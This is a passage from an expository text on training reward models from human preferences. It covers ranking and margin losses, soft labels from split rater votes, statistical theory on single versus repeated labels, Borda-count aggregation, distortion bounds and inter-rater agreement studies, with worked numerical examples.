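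To keep the comparisons from one prompt together, they treated them as a single element of a batch, the group of examples behind one adjustment. The model scores each of the nine responses once, and the training program works out the 36 losses and averages them:

loss = −[1 / (K(K − 1)/2)] × the sum of log σ(r_w − r_l) over all pairs.

A batch held 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons. Grouping the comparisons by prompt took much less computation and gave better predictions on new data. Because of the averaging, a ranking of nine responses also counts no more than a ranking of four, as Lambert notes. But the comparisons in each ranking still reflect one rater's opinion. If a contractor's dislike of bulleted lists decided 20 of the 36 comparisons in a ranking of nine, it still makes up more than half of what the model learns from that prompt.

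InstructGPT's rating software encouraged contractors to mark responses of similar quality as tied, but Ouyang and colleagues dropped the ties before training, which discarded the information that those responses were about equally good. Christiano and colleagues had kept ties and counted each one as half a choice for each option. The loss for a tie is smallest when the two rewards are equal, so it trains the model to score the two options about equally.

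Another approach treats the ranking as a single event. The Plackett–Luce model imagines the rater picking the best response from the full set, then the best of those left, and so on, and multiplies the probabilities of these picks. Suppose a third response to the dog prompt, C, has a reward of 0. The probability of the order A, B, C is

[e^1.2 / (e^1.2 + e^0.4 + e^0)] × [e^0.4 / (e^0.4 + e^0)] = 0.57 × 0.60 = 0.34,

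and the loss is −log 0.34, or about 1.07. With only two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again. Stopping after the first pick gives a loss for best-of-four choices like those that Ziegler and colleagues collected. Lambert reports that the early Starling chat models used a loss of this type.

For some Llama 3 prompts, Meta had people edit the chosen response to improve it. This produced a ranking with the edited response first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. Meta put each prompt and all its responses, shuffled at random, into one row of training data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that this made training more efficient without making the reward model less accurate.

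### Using the strength of a preference

Many datasets also record how much better the rater thought the preferred response was. Lambert says that people usually ignore this and keep only which response the rater preferred. Several losses do use it, mostly by adding a number to the Bradley–Terry formula.

For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues subtracted a margin *m* from the gap, using a larger margin for stronger preferences. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that one set of margins Touvron and colleagues tried was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for the weakest grade. With these margins, if the rater had called A significantly better, the model's gap of 0.8 would be 2.2 short of the margin. The loss would rise from 0.37 to 2.31, and training would push the two rewards much further apart.

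Wang and colleagues multiply the loss by the strength instead, which works like repeating the comparison two or three times in the dataset. They argue that this penalizes already correct predictions less. If the rater's preference is at the strongest of three levels, a gap of 1 in the right direction gives a margin loss of 2.13 and a scaled loss of 0.94. When the gap is 3 in the wrong direction, the scaled loss is larger, at 9.15 against 6.00.

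Some developers turn the strength of the rater's preference into a probability, for example by treating "significantly better" as a 95% chance that the response is preferred. The table shows the result of each formula for the dog comparison, where the gap *d* is 0.8, if the rater chose the strongest grade.

| Loss | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | −log σ(*d*) | 0.37 |
| Margin, with *m* = 3 | −log σ(*d* − *m*) | 2.31 |
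| Scaled, with *m* = 3 | −*m* log σ(*d*) | 1.11 |
| Probability from strength, with *p* = 0.95 | −*p* log σ(*d*) − (1 − *p*) log σ(−*d*) | 0.41 |

Touvron and colleagues reported that the margin made their helpfulness model more accurate, especially on pairs where the responses clearly differed. Those pairs were already easier without the margin. The final model predicted the rater's choice for 80.7% of the pairs marked "significantly better" but only 54.7% of those in the weakest grade, where chance would give 50%. Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less as the dataset grew.

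All of these formulas give more influence to raters who choose stronger labels. Under the scaled loss, a contractor who calls every preferred response "much better" has three times the influence of an equally careful colleague who always says "slightly better". Wang and colleagues expect their loss to be less sensitive to rating errors, because raters make more mistakes when the difference is slight. This is reasonable, but it doesn't account for raters who choose stronger labels by temperament. When only one person judges each comparison, there is no second grade to compare theirs with.

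Afsharrad and colleagues object that the formulas contain no account of how raters choose a grade, and that developers have to pick the margins or weights by hand. They use an ordinal model instead, a standard statistical tool for answers that have an order but no fixed spacing. It places thresholds along the range of possible gaps and learns their positions together with the rewards. With *t*ₖ as the threshold at the upper end of grade *k*, and the grades running from strongly against A to strongly for A,

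P(grade *k* or lower) = σ(*t*ₖ − *d*),

and the probability of one particular grade is the difference between two neighbouring values. Suppose there are five grades, with thresholds at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2. For a gap of 0.8, the model predicts a 23% chance of "A much better", 34% for "A slightly better", 21% for a tie, 16% for "B slightly better" and 6% for "B much better". The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the grade that the rater chose. For "A slightly better" it is 1.07.

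They compared this with the margin, scaled and probability losses on three small language models and two datasets, using two benchmarks. The version with symmetric thresholds had the highest average in seven of the 12 combinations. Its advantage was clearer in predicting the raters' grades. On 448 held-out comparisons, its predictions were within one grade 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.7% for the best of the other methods, even after the researchers had fitted thresholds to that method's rewards.

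They also report that when their model ranked a pair wrongly, the average gap between the two rewards was 0.5, compared with 3.8 for a standard Bradley–Terry model. These gaps are hard to compare because different losses can produce rewards on different scales. Their model also made fewer mistakes, 282 instead of 433, and that count doesn't depend on scale. However, the researchers trained every model for eight passes through the data, and both Ouyang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues found that Bradley–Terry models overfit after one, so the standard model may have done better with less training.

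Learned thresholds could help when one person has rated everything. If that person calls even small differences "much better", the thresholds can move closer together to compensate. Afsharrad and colleagues tested something similar by shifting labels by one grade, and benchmark scores changed little even when they shifted every label. Differences in habits within a team of raters are harder to correct for, because all the raters share one set of thresholds.

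### Learning from scores, and a matched comparison

When raters score responses separately, a developer can train the reward model to predict the scores. The usual method is regression, with the squared error as the loss:

loss = (predicted score − rater's score)².

If the raters' average score for a response is 3.3 and the model predicts 2.8, the loss is the squared difference, 0.25. The predictions use the raters' scale, so a 4 from a model trained on HelpSteer2 means "perfectly helpful" whatever the prompt. Developers can therefore use such a model to keep only responses above a fixed score, which isn't possible with a Bradley–Terry model because its zero point is arbitrary.

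Regression has a disadvantage: it also learns how strict the raters are. Suppose one rater scores two responses 2 and 1, and a more generous rater scores them 4 and 3. The raters agree about which response is better and by how much, so a loss that used only the difference would treat their ratings alike, but regression receives targets two points apart for each response. HelpSteer2 reduces the problem by averaging scores from at least three raters. If each response has only one rater and the raters vary, some of the differences between scores will come from the raters' strictness. If the same rater scores every response, their strictness at least affects all the scores in the same way, as long as it doesn't drift.

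Before *HelpSteer2-Preference*, it was hard to tell which method worked better because no public dataset had both scores and direct comparisons for the same responses. Wang and colleagues had both and trained versions of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on each. They tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each paired with a better and a worse response. The overall score is the average accuracy across four categories: ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

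| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry, standard | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry with margin | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, scaled | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then standard Bradley–Terry | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then Bradley–Terry with margin | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness regression, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |

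Wang and colleagues conclude that the two methods perform about equally well at their best, scoring 93.0 and 92.7, and that using all the information in the ratings matters more than the format. Combining the methods scored 93.7. Extending the changes made in the last stage of training then raised the score to 94.1, the highest on the benchmark at the time.

These differences are small. With this many prompts, chance alone gives each score a margin of roughly half a point, and the team used RewardBench scores to choose which saved version of each model to report. The methods were also matched on prompts and responses, but not on the amount of training. The team trained the Bradley–Terry models for one pass over the 6,766 comparisons that remained after contested pairs were filtered out, and the regression models for two passes over the HelpSteer2 scores. The result is good evidence that neither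 method is far ahead, but a difference of a few tenths of a point can't establish which is better.

A follow-up test suggests that the finer distinctions in the direct comparisons helped in training. When Wang and colleagues turned the HelpSteer2 scores into comparisons and used those for the second stage, the model scored 92.9, no better than with regression alone. The written reasons were less useful. The best model trained to write out its full reasons before choosing scored 88.1, while a similar model trained only to name the better response scored 90.0.

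Leaving contested pairs in the training data lowered the RewardBench score from 93.7 to 92.7. But RewardBench treats one response in each pair as correct and has no contested answers, so none of these scores measures how well a method represents disagreement or predicts which answers people would contest.

### A vote of three to two

When five raters judge the dog prompt and three choose A, the developer can turn their votes into training data in several ways. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), a paper on collective control of AI, distinguishes between methods that learn directly from conflicting labels and methods that first reduce them to one target. The target can be a hard label, usually the majority choice, or a soft label that keeps the proportions of the votes.

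Under majority vote, the training data contain one row in which A beats B, and the loss is −log σ(*d*), where *d* is A's reward minus B's. The loss keeps falling as this gap grows, from 0.37 at a gap of 0.8 to 0.05 at 3 and 0.007 at 5. No finite gap minimizes it, so only other comparisons or the end of training stop the rewards from moving further apart.

A soft label records that 60% of the raters chose A. The loss weighs the two possible choices accordingly:

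loss = −0.6 log σ(*d*) − 0.4 log σ(−*d*).

The slope of the soft-label loss is σ(*d*) − 0.6, so the loss is smallest when the model predicts a 60% chance that a rater would choose A. The gap that minimizes the loss is therefore ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. The reward model in the example currently has a gap of 0.8, which training on the soft label would narrow toward 0.41. Training on the majority label would widen it, even though both labels come from the same five votes.

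If the developer keeps the labels separate, there are five rows, three in which A wins and two in which B wins. Their losses add up to

loss = −3 log σ(*d*) − 2 log σ(−*d*),

which is five times the soft-label loss and has its minimum in the same place.

| Training data | What remains of the vote | Best-fitting gap |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A won | None, since a wider gap always fits better |
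| Soft label | 60% chose A | 0.41 |
| Separate labels | Three chose A and two chose B | 0.41 |

Using separate labels instead of a soft label gives a comparison with five raters five times the weight of a comparison with one, unless the developer corrects for this. If the program shuffles the rows, it also adjusts the reward model five separate times on the same two responses, the kind of repetition that led to overfitting on InstructGPT's rankings. But if each row identifies the rater, the developer can see from separate labels that the two people who chose B also preferred longer answers elsewhere, which a soft label doesn't record.

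Developers also have to decide how to count ties. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), which trains reward models to predict the spread of rewards as well as the average, counts a tie as half a vote for each response. It ignores strength of preference, so "clearly better" and "slightly better" both count as one vote. Three votes for A and two for B produce a soft label of 0.6, and so do one vote for A and four ties. The label is therefore the same whether the raters disagree or four of the five think the responses are equally good.

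Other losses can fit the same proportions. According to *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), the standard Bradley–Terry model treats raters as "interchangeable sensors of a single value system". The paper's method instead minimises the squared difference between the predicted probability that a rater chooses A and the share of raters who did. For the dog prompt, this also gives a gap of 0.41. The paper uses the same measure for evaluation, because ordinary accuracy only checks whether the model scores the majority's choice higher. Gaps of 0.41 and 5 are equally accurate in that sense, but the squared error is zero for a gap of 0.41 and about 0.15 for a gap of 5, which corresponds to a prediction that 99% of raters would choose A.

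None of this helps when each comparison has only one rater, because the share of votes for A is always 0% or 100%, making the soft label the same as the hard one. If only one of the five raters had judged the dog prompt, there would have been a 40% chance of B being labeled better. Over many similar comparisons, labels from different raters may average out to roughly the true split. The developer could also ask the rater for a probability, which *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* lists as another source of soft labels, but an answer of "60%" would express that rater's own doubt rather than the split among raters.

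## What statistical theory says one label or one rater can reveal

Statistical theory can quantify the tradeoff between labelling new comparisons and relabelling old ones. For estimating a pattern across thousands of comparisons, labelling a new comparison is often more useful than relabelling an old one.

### The case for one label per comparison

Suppose a developer wants to know how much people prefer long answers to short ones, averaged over all prompts and raters. In each comparison, a rater chooses between a long answer and a short one, and the developer records +1 for the long answer or −1 for the short one. An average of 0 means people choose each equally often, and 0.2 means they choose the long answer 60% of the time.

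Some prompts suit long answers better than others, and some raters like long answers more than others do. As an invented example, suppose the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) in preference for long answers is 0.20 between comparisons and 0.05 between raters. The remaining 0.75 comes from occasional carelessness and from individual raters' reactions to particular answers.

Leave the differences between raters aside for now. With *k* labels on each of *n* comparisons, the error variance of the estimated average is

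0.20/*n* + 0.75/(*nk*).

If the developer collects 1,000 labels in total, *nk* is 1,000 and the second term is 0.00075 however the labels are divided among comparisons. The first term shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. One label on each of 1,000 comparisons gives an error variance of 0.00020 + 0.00075 = 0.00095. Four labels on each of 250 comparisons give the developer more information about each comparison but cover only a quarter as many prompts, and the error variance is 0.00080 + 0.00075 = 0.00155, which is 63% higher.

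This assumes that a new comparison costs nothing beyond the label. If preparing a comparison cost as much as labelling it, two labels per comparison would give the lowest error for a given budget. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) describes earlier work with similar conclusions. Sheng and colleagues found in 2008 that the value of relabelling depends on these relative costs, and Ipeirotis and colleagues found in 2014 that relabelling helps only when workers are unreliable enough.

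The calculation also assumes that the developer wants an average over many prompts. A developer who needs to know what people prefer on one particular comparison, perhaps for a test set, has to collect several labels for it.

### More labels can't replace more raters

If *R* raters share the labeling equally, the differences between them add 0.05/*R* to the error variance. This is 0.0025 with twenty raters and 0.05 with one, no matter how many labels that one rater supplies.

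| Labels collected, one per comparison | Raters | Error variance | Typical error in the share choosing long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.00345 | 2.9 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.05095 | 11.3 percentage points |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.05001 | 11.2 percentage points |

Collecting a hundred times as many labels from a single rater would improve the estimate by about a tenth of a percentage point. The extra labels would measure that rater's taste more precisely, which is useful if the model is only for that person.

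The result depends heavily on the value of 0.05, and the right value for a task such as judging backflips might be close to zero. The formula also treats the raters as a random sample of the people the developer cares about. Contractors selected for agreeing with the same researchers aren't such a sample, so hiring twenty of them would probably reduce the error by less than the table shows.

### Two explanations for 72% agreement

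The raters who compared summaries for Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other 72% of the time. One explanation is that every comparison has an answer that all sufficiently careful raters would reach, and each rater gets it wrong 17% of the time. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.83² + 0.17² ≈ 0.72.

Raters could also agree 72% of the time if nobody makes mistakes, but people are evenly split on 56% of comparisons and unanimous on the other 44%. Two raters would then agree on all of the unanimous comparisons and half of the rest, which gives 0.44 + 0.56 × 0.5 = 0.72.

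A developer can't tell from a single label on a comparison whether raters make random mistakes or people are evenly split, and should respond differently in each case. More labels will recover the right answer if the problem is random mistakes. If people are evenly split, no number of labels will produce a right answer, so the developer has to decide whose preference to follow or whether to serve people differently.

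Three labels per comparison can help distinguish these explanations. Suppose a researcher who is as error-prone as the raters judges the same comparisons. If there is a shared answer, a majority vote of three raters matches it 92% of the time and should agree with the researcher about 78% of the time. If people are evenly split on some comparisons, the majority vote on those is as random as a single label, so agreement with the researcher should stay at 72%.

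The rise from 72% to 77% in Stiennon and colleagues' data is much closer to what random mistakes would produce. However, real comparisons needn't be either evenly split or unanimous. If a share *q* of raters choose the more popular response, a vote of three raises agreement with one more rater by

*q*(1 − *q*)(2*q* − 1)².

The gain in agreement with the researcher from using a vote of three instead of one rater is zero when raters are evenly split or unanimous, and it peaks at about 6 percentage points when the split is near 85 to 15. If two-thirds of comparisons split 70 to 30 and the rest were unanimous, raters would again agree 72% of the time, but a vote of three would raise agreement with the researcher only to about 74%. The observed 77% would fit a dataset in which about four-fifths of comparisons had a shared answer with 17% errors and the rest followed the even-split pattern, but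 many other mixtures would fit too.

These calculations assume that errors are independent and that everyone makes them at the same rate, but neither was true of this project. The researchers had trained the raters to agree with them, and the rate of agreement ranged from about 65% to about 85%, depending on the rater and the difficulty of the comparison. If the raters share a misunderstanding that the researcher doesn't, voting won't correct it, and agreement with the researcher will rise less than calculated. The paper gives no margin of error for the rise to 77%. Similar figures in the paper have standard errors of 2 to 4 points, so the true rise could be noticeably smaller or larger.

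Even a rise to 78% wouldn't prove that anyone had made a mistake. If 17% of people sincerely preferred the less popular response on every comparison, all of these percentages would be the same. Asking different people can show how lopsided opinion is but not why the minority disagrees.

### Learning from similar comparisons

Defenders of single labels can reply that a reward model learns from many comparisons together. It is trained on hundreds of complaints about noisy neighbours, so if one rater misclicks on the barking-dog prompt, the labels on similar prompts will partly correct the mistake.

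Pooling also gives some evidence about why raters disagree. If every comparison has a shared answer and raters err 17% of the time, a perfect model could predict 83% of new labels. If people are evenly split on 56% of comparisons, no model could predict more than 72%. A reward model that scored 80% would rule out the even-split explanation. A score of 70% would be consistent with either explanation, since the model might just be weak.

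Khetan and colleagues took this idea further in work on classifying images. Their algorithm first trains a model on the original labels. It then compares each worker's labels with the model's predictions to estimate the worker's accuracy, assuming that careless workers' labels will differ from the predictions more often. It uses these estimates to soften the labels. In the simplest case, with two possible answers, a label from a worker who seems to be 80% accurate becomes a soft label of 0.8. The algorithm then trains the model again, and two rounds were enough for a substantial improvement.

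Standard methods for estimating worker quality compare workers with each other, so they fail when each example has only one label. This method instead compares each worker's labels with the model's predictions. The mathematical analysis favours one label per example when workers are at least 82.5% accurate. Raters who err 17% of the time would just meet this threshold, but it comes from comparing upper bounds on the error and is only a rough guide. In the simulations, single labels worked best even when only about a fifth of the workers were reliable and the others guessed.

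The method requires a record of who supplied each label and many labels from each worker. It also assumes there is a correct answer the model can learn, which is reasonable for labelling a photograph of a cat but less so for judging advice about neighbours. If most raters prefer long answers, a careful rater who prefers short ones will often disagree with the model, and the algorithm will treat that rater as careless.

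A single-rater dataset has the opposite problem. The model is trained on that rater's choices, and the same choices are then checked against its predictions. This may reveal an occasional slip, because a slip conflicts with the rater's other choices, but it won't reveal a consistent preference for brevity, because the model will have learned that preference too.

### Separating noise from lasting differences

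*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous choices between two responses determine only the average preference. Suppose a comparison splits 50 to 50. Everyone might be choosing at random, half of the people might always prefer A and the other half B, or everyone might think the responses are equally good and pick one arbitrarily because the software doesn't allow ties. No analysis of anonymous forced choices can tell these cases apart, even with unlimited labels.

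Asking the same person twice can separate random choices from lasting preferences. If raters err at random 17% of the time, two people will disagree 28% of the time, and one person's two answers will differ just as often. If 17% of people sincerely prefer the less popular response, two people will still disagree 28% of the time, but each person will give the same answer twice. More generally, Saravanan and colleagues show that the rate at which two people disagree, minus the rate at which one person's two answers differ, is half the variance between raters' average answers on a scale from −1 to 1. In this example, the variance is 0 if the disagreement comes from random mistakes and 0.56 if it comes from sincere preferences.

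Estimating this for every comparison would take far too many labels. In their simulations, Saravanan and colleagues used 512 ordinary labels and up to 64 repeated pairs per comparison. But a developer who only wants the average over a dataset can collect repeated labels for a modest sample. With 500 comparisons, each judged twice by one person and once by another, the standard error on a disagreement rate of 28% is about 2 percentage points, which is easily small enough to distinguish a gap of 28 points from no gap.

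The calculation requires a person's second answer to be independent of the first, apart from that person's lasting tendencies. Someone who remembers the first answer may repeat it, which would make a random choice look like a firm preference. Lasting differences between raters also don't necessarily reflect different values, since two raters may have read the instructions differently. Repeating the question doesn't reveal hidden ties, because raters need a way to declare a tie or decline to choose, which several of the large projects didn't allow.

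Knowing which rater gave each label can provide some of the same information, even when no comparison is repeated exactly. Suppose half of the raters choose the short answer 80% of the time and the other half choose it 20% of the time. Short and long answers then each win half of the comparisons overall, which looks like pure indifference if the labels are anonymous. But two labels from the same person will favour the same length 68% of the time, compared with 50% if every choice were an independent coin toss.

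Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that standard estimation methods can't reliably recover the variance in people's preferences from anonymous data, but that pairs of labels from the same person make this possible. The two labels can be on different comparisons, because a model trained on many such pairs can estimate how one person would answer the same comparison twice. But discovering that people differ is easier than working out what each group wants. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), Chidambaram and colleagues argue that choices between two responses can be insufficient when groups with different tastes are hidden in the data, and that developers may need richer feedback, such as judgements of three responses.

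Even a developer who knows which rater gave each label may need outside information to tell how attentive a rater is. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) considers ordinary chatbot users who choose between responses from a stronger and a weaker model. If a user picks the stronger model's response 60% of the time, the user may be fully attentive and the stronger model may deserve to win 60% of the time. Or the stronger model may always deserve to win, and the user may pay attention only 20% of the time and guess otherwise. The user's choices have the same distribution in both cases.

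Cai and Li suggest that a few tens of labels from engineers or language experts could establish how often the stronger model should win. The main version of their method assumes that this rate is the same for every user. A user who prefers the weaker model's style would therefore look inattentive, so the developer would filter out that user's labels.

### What a reward model learns from a mixed group

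When raters differ and nobody records who they are, Bradley–Terry training still produces one ranking of the responses. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this ranking follows the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks candidates by total points. With three candidates, a voter's favourite gets two points, the next gets one and the last gets none.

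Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. If a response earns one point for each response ranked below it, A averages 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points, B averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4, and C averages 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. The reward model gives B the highest reward, although 60% of raters prefer A to either alternative.

This happens because training settles when the gradients from different labels cancel out, which is when each response's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. A response with a higher reward has a higher predicted win rate against every opponent, so the rewards must rank the responses in the same order as their actual average win rates. In this example, the best-fitting rewards are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C.

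| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first response | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The model gets all three comparisons wrong by about 18 points, and the errors cancel in the averages. More labels wouldn't help, since the proof assumes unlimited data. The proof also assumes that developers choose pairs uniformly at random and that the model can give each response any reward. Real reward models must generalise from far fewer comparisons, so they will follow the rule only approximately.

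Collecting several labels per comparison can change which response wins, depending on how the developer uses them. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, that taking a majority vote on each comparison before training leads to a different rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. Under this rule, response A comes first because it wins two contests and B wins one. If the developer hires one rater instead, the reward model has a 60% chance of putting A first and a 40% chance of putting B first.

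None of these results is obviously right. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours responses that are broadly acceptable over responses with strong but narrower support. The better choice depends on how strong people's preferences are, which the labels don't record. If the 60% like B almost as much as A, while the 40% find A useless, then B is the better choice. If the 40% only slightly prefer B, A may be better.

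Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which this omission harms a minority. A company trains a chatbot to advise on college admissions, using ratings from customers who are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. The reward model learns to discourage this information, even though it is only a small nuisance to most users and could determine whether others can afford college. In theory, training by regression on numerical scores avoids this problem if all raters use the scale the same way, because it converges on the average score.

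The Borda ranking also depends on which responses the developer includes. If C made up less than a fifth of the sampled responses in the example, with A and B equally common, A would come first instead of B. Language models often produce several versions of the same answer, so an accident of sampling could change the result. To test how common such reversals might be, Shirali and colleagues estimated how much different groups liked each answer to 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136.

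Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who prefer A pretended to rank C above B, B's score would fall from 1.4 to 0.8, and A would win with 1.2. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) mentions a training method by Kleine Buening and colleagues designed to limit the benefit of misreporting.

### How far the result can fall short

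Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much people might lose when a developer has comparisons but doesn't know how much each person values each response. They assign each person a utility between 0 and 1 for each response. The distortion of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 2 means that people could end up with half the achievable average utility.

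They assume that each person chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model with that person's own utilities. A number β sets how reliably the choices follow the utilities. If a person values one response at 1 and another at 0, they choose the better one 73% of the time when β is 1 and 99% of the time when β is 5. When each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

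provided there are enough possible responses. The limit is about 1.08 when β is 1 and 2.5 when β is 5, and no number of additional people can lower it.

More reliable choices reveal less about how strongly people prefer one response to another. When choices are noisy, people choose a response they like much better more often than one they like slightly better, so the frequency of their choices indicates the strength of their preference. That difference in frequency nearly disappears when choices are almost certain, so a strong preference looks much the same as a mild one.

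The proof constructs a population whose labels reveal nothing useful. For example, let β be 5 and suppose there are many possible responses. About 20% of people value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 80% value the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The special response has an average utility of about 0.20, compared with 0.08 for any other. But the minority almost always picks the special response, which exactly balances the majority's weaker preference against it, so every comparison splits 50 to 50 and the developer can't tell which response is special.

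Ordinary RLHF can do worse than this limit. If the policy can move freely away from its starting model, RLHF's worst-case distortion for large β is between roughly β and β²/4. The lower figure is about twice the best possible distortion. If the policy's movement is restricted, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. The example behind that result relies on a large mismatch between the responses people compare and those the starting model usually produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match.

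They also show that another method, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches the best possible limit. Without first giving every response a reward, it looks for a mix of responses that no other allowed mix would beat on average in direct comparisons. In the example with A, B and C, it would choose A, because A beats both alternatives.

Knowing more about the people who supply the labels can help further, even with one label per person. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a method that achieves the same limit for every group in a list at once, including overlapping groups. The developer needs to know which groups each person belongs to, both during training and when the model is in use. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response and the policy is free to choose it, the group's distortion approaches 1, meaning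 almost nothing is lost.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training and other ratings to measure the results. The worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning. Judging by both figures, losses in practice may be well below those in the worst-case examples, although choosing a coffee is much simpler than judging a chatbot's advice.

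Several linked comparisons from each person could also help. Gölz and colleagues' limit applies to one comparison per person, so it doesn't rule out a method that uses the connections between a person's answers, but ordinary RLHF and Nash learning don't use them. In the extreme case where one person answers every comparison many times and chooses as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, ordinary training recovers that person's utilities, apart from the arbitrary zero point. It can then find the best response for that person, but everyone else's utilities remain unknown.

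## Agreement studies: what happens when several people judge the same comparison

Published studies usually find that two people who judge the same AI responses pick the same one about 55% to 80% of the time. The table gives the rates from four early projects at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Task | Two researchers | Researcher and rater | Two raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiest of four story continuations (OpenAI, 2019) | 62% | 44% | 38% |
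| Best of four Reddit summaries (OpenAI, 2019) | 61% | 38% | 46% |
| Better of two Reddit summaries (OpenAI, 2020) | 73% | 77% | 72% |
| Responses to InstructGPT prompts (OpenAI, 2022) | – | – | 72.6% if screened, 77.3% if not |
| Better or worse of two chat replies (Anthropic, 2022) | – | 63% | – |

For the 2019 figures, Ziegler and colleagues had five workers answer 5% of the questions, and later had two researchers answer 100 of those. On the summaries, workers matched each other more often than they matched the researchers. This could happen if many of them used the same shortcut, such as checking for copied sentences. On the story task they matched the researchers slightly more often than each other, which looks more like ordinary carelessness. With margins of 2 to 5 points, both patterns are tentative. (The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as the rates between researchers and workers,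 but its appendix gives them as the rates between workers.)

In the 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues trained the raters to judge summaries as they did, and the raters agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. Researchers agreed with each other less often when the comparison was harder, about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same RLHF-trained policy and about 80% when they compared a person's summary with one from an earlier model. When they discussed the comparisons first, they agreed about 95% of the time.

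OpenAI's main contractors for InstructGPT agreed with each other less often than a second group from the same suppliers, by nearly 5 points. This is unexpected because the main contractors had passed a screening test that partly measured agreement with the researchers, and the second group hadn't taken it. The test may have selected for something other than agreement, or the second group may have had easier comparisons.

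*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports the lowest two-way agreement, 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. The researchers measured it only afterwards, on about 320 comparisons. They called the figure poor but suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model also did several points worse on it than on the full test set. The reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it had learned only from crowdworkers' choices. One would expect this if training averages out some of the individual workers' mistakes.

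### Why the percentages can't be ranked

The table shows 61% agreement among the 2019 researchers, who chose among four responses, and 73% among the 2020 researchers, who chose between two. If every option is equally popular, these rates give kappas of 0.48 and 0.46, so the two groups agreed about equally well once chance agreement is accounted for.

Ties can shift the figure even more. In *MT-Bench*, a 2023 study in which people compared chatbot answers, raters agreed about 63% of the time with ties counted as an answer and 81% without them, according to *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on emotional-support chatbots. Both numbers are correct, but a reader who saw them in separate papers might think one group of raters was much better than the other.

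Agreement also depends on what raters are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.7% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. To give a single verdict on a helpful but risky answer, a rater must decide how much risk the help is worth, and people weigh this differently.

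Researchers disagree about whether people are more consistent when they compare responses or when they judge them one at a time. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had five people judge AI-generated videos both ways. They agreed 77.3% of the time on whether a single video passed or failed, but only 54.7% of the time when comparing two. Part of that difference arises because pass or fail has fewer possible answers, so people agree more often by chance. The paper's kappas, which correct for this, are closer together, at 0.49 and 0.35, and imply chance agreement of about 55% for pass or fail and 30% for comparisons. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found the reverse for experts judging aesthetics, who agreed more when comparing than when scoring on a scale. One expert averaged 2.30 and another 3.65, and the share of scores at the extremes of the scale ranged from 10%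 to 81%.

Kappa doesn't make studies comparable either. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how chatbots use information about a user, two people checked 200 test items. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but their kappa was exactly 0 because nearly every answer was the same.

Agreement rates are most useful for comparisons within one study, where the same people judged the same sort of item under the same rules. This is why the difference between 65% and 80% for Stiennon and colleagues' researchers is informative. The difference between OpenAI's 73% and Anthropic's 63% could come from the raters, the responses, the instructions or the sample.

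### Agreement on recent models' responses

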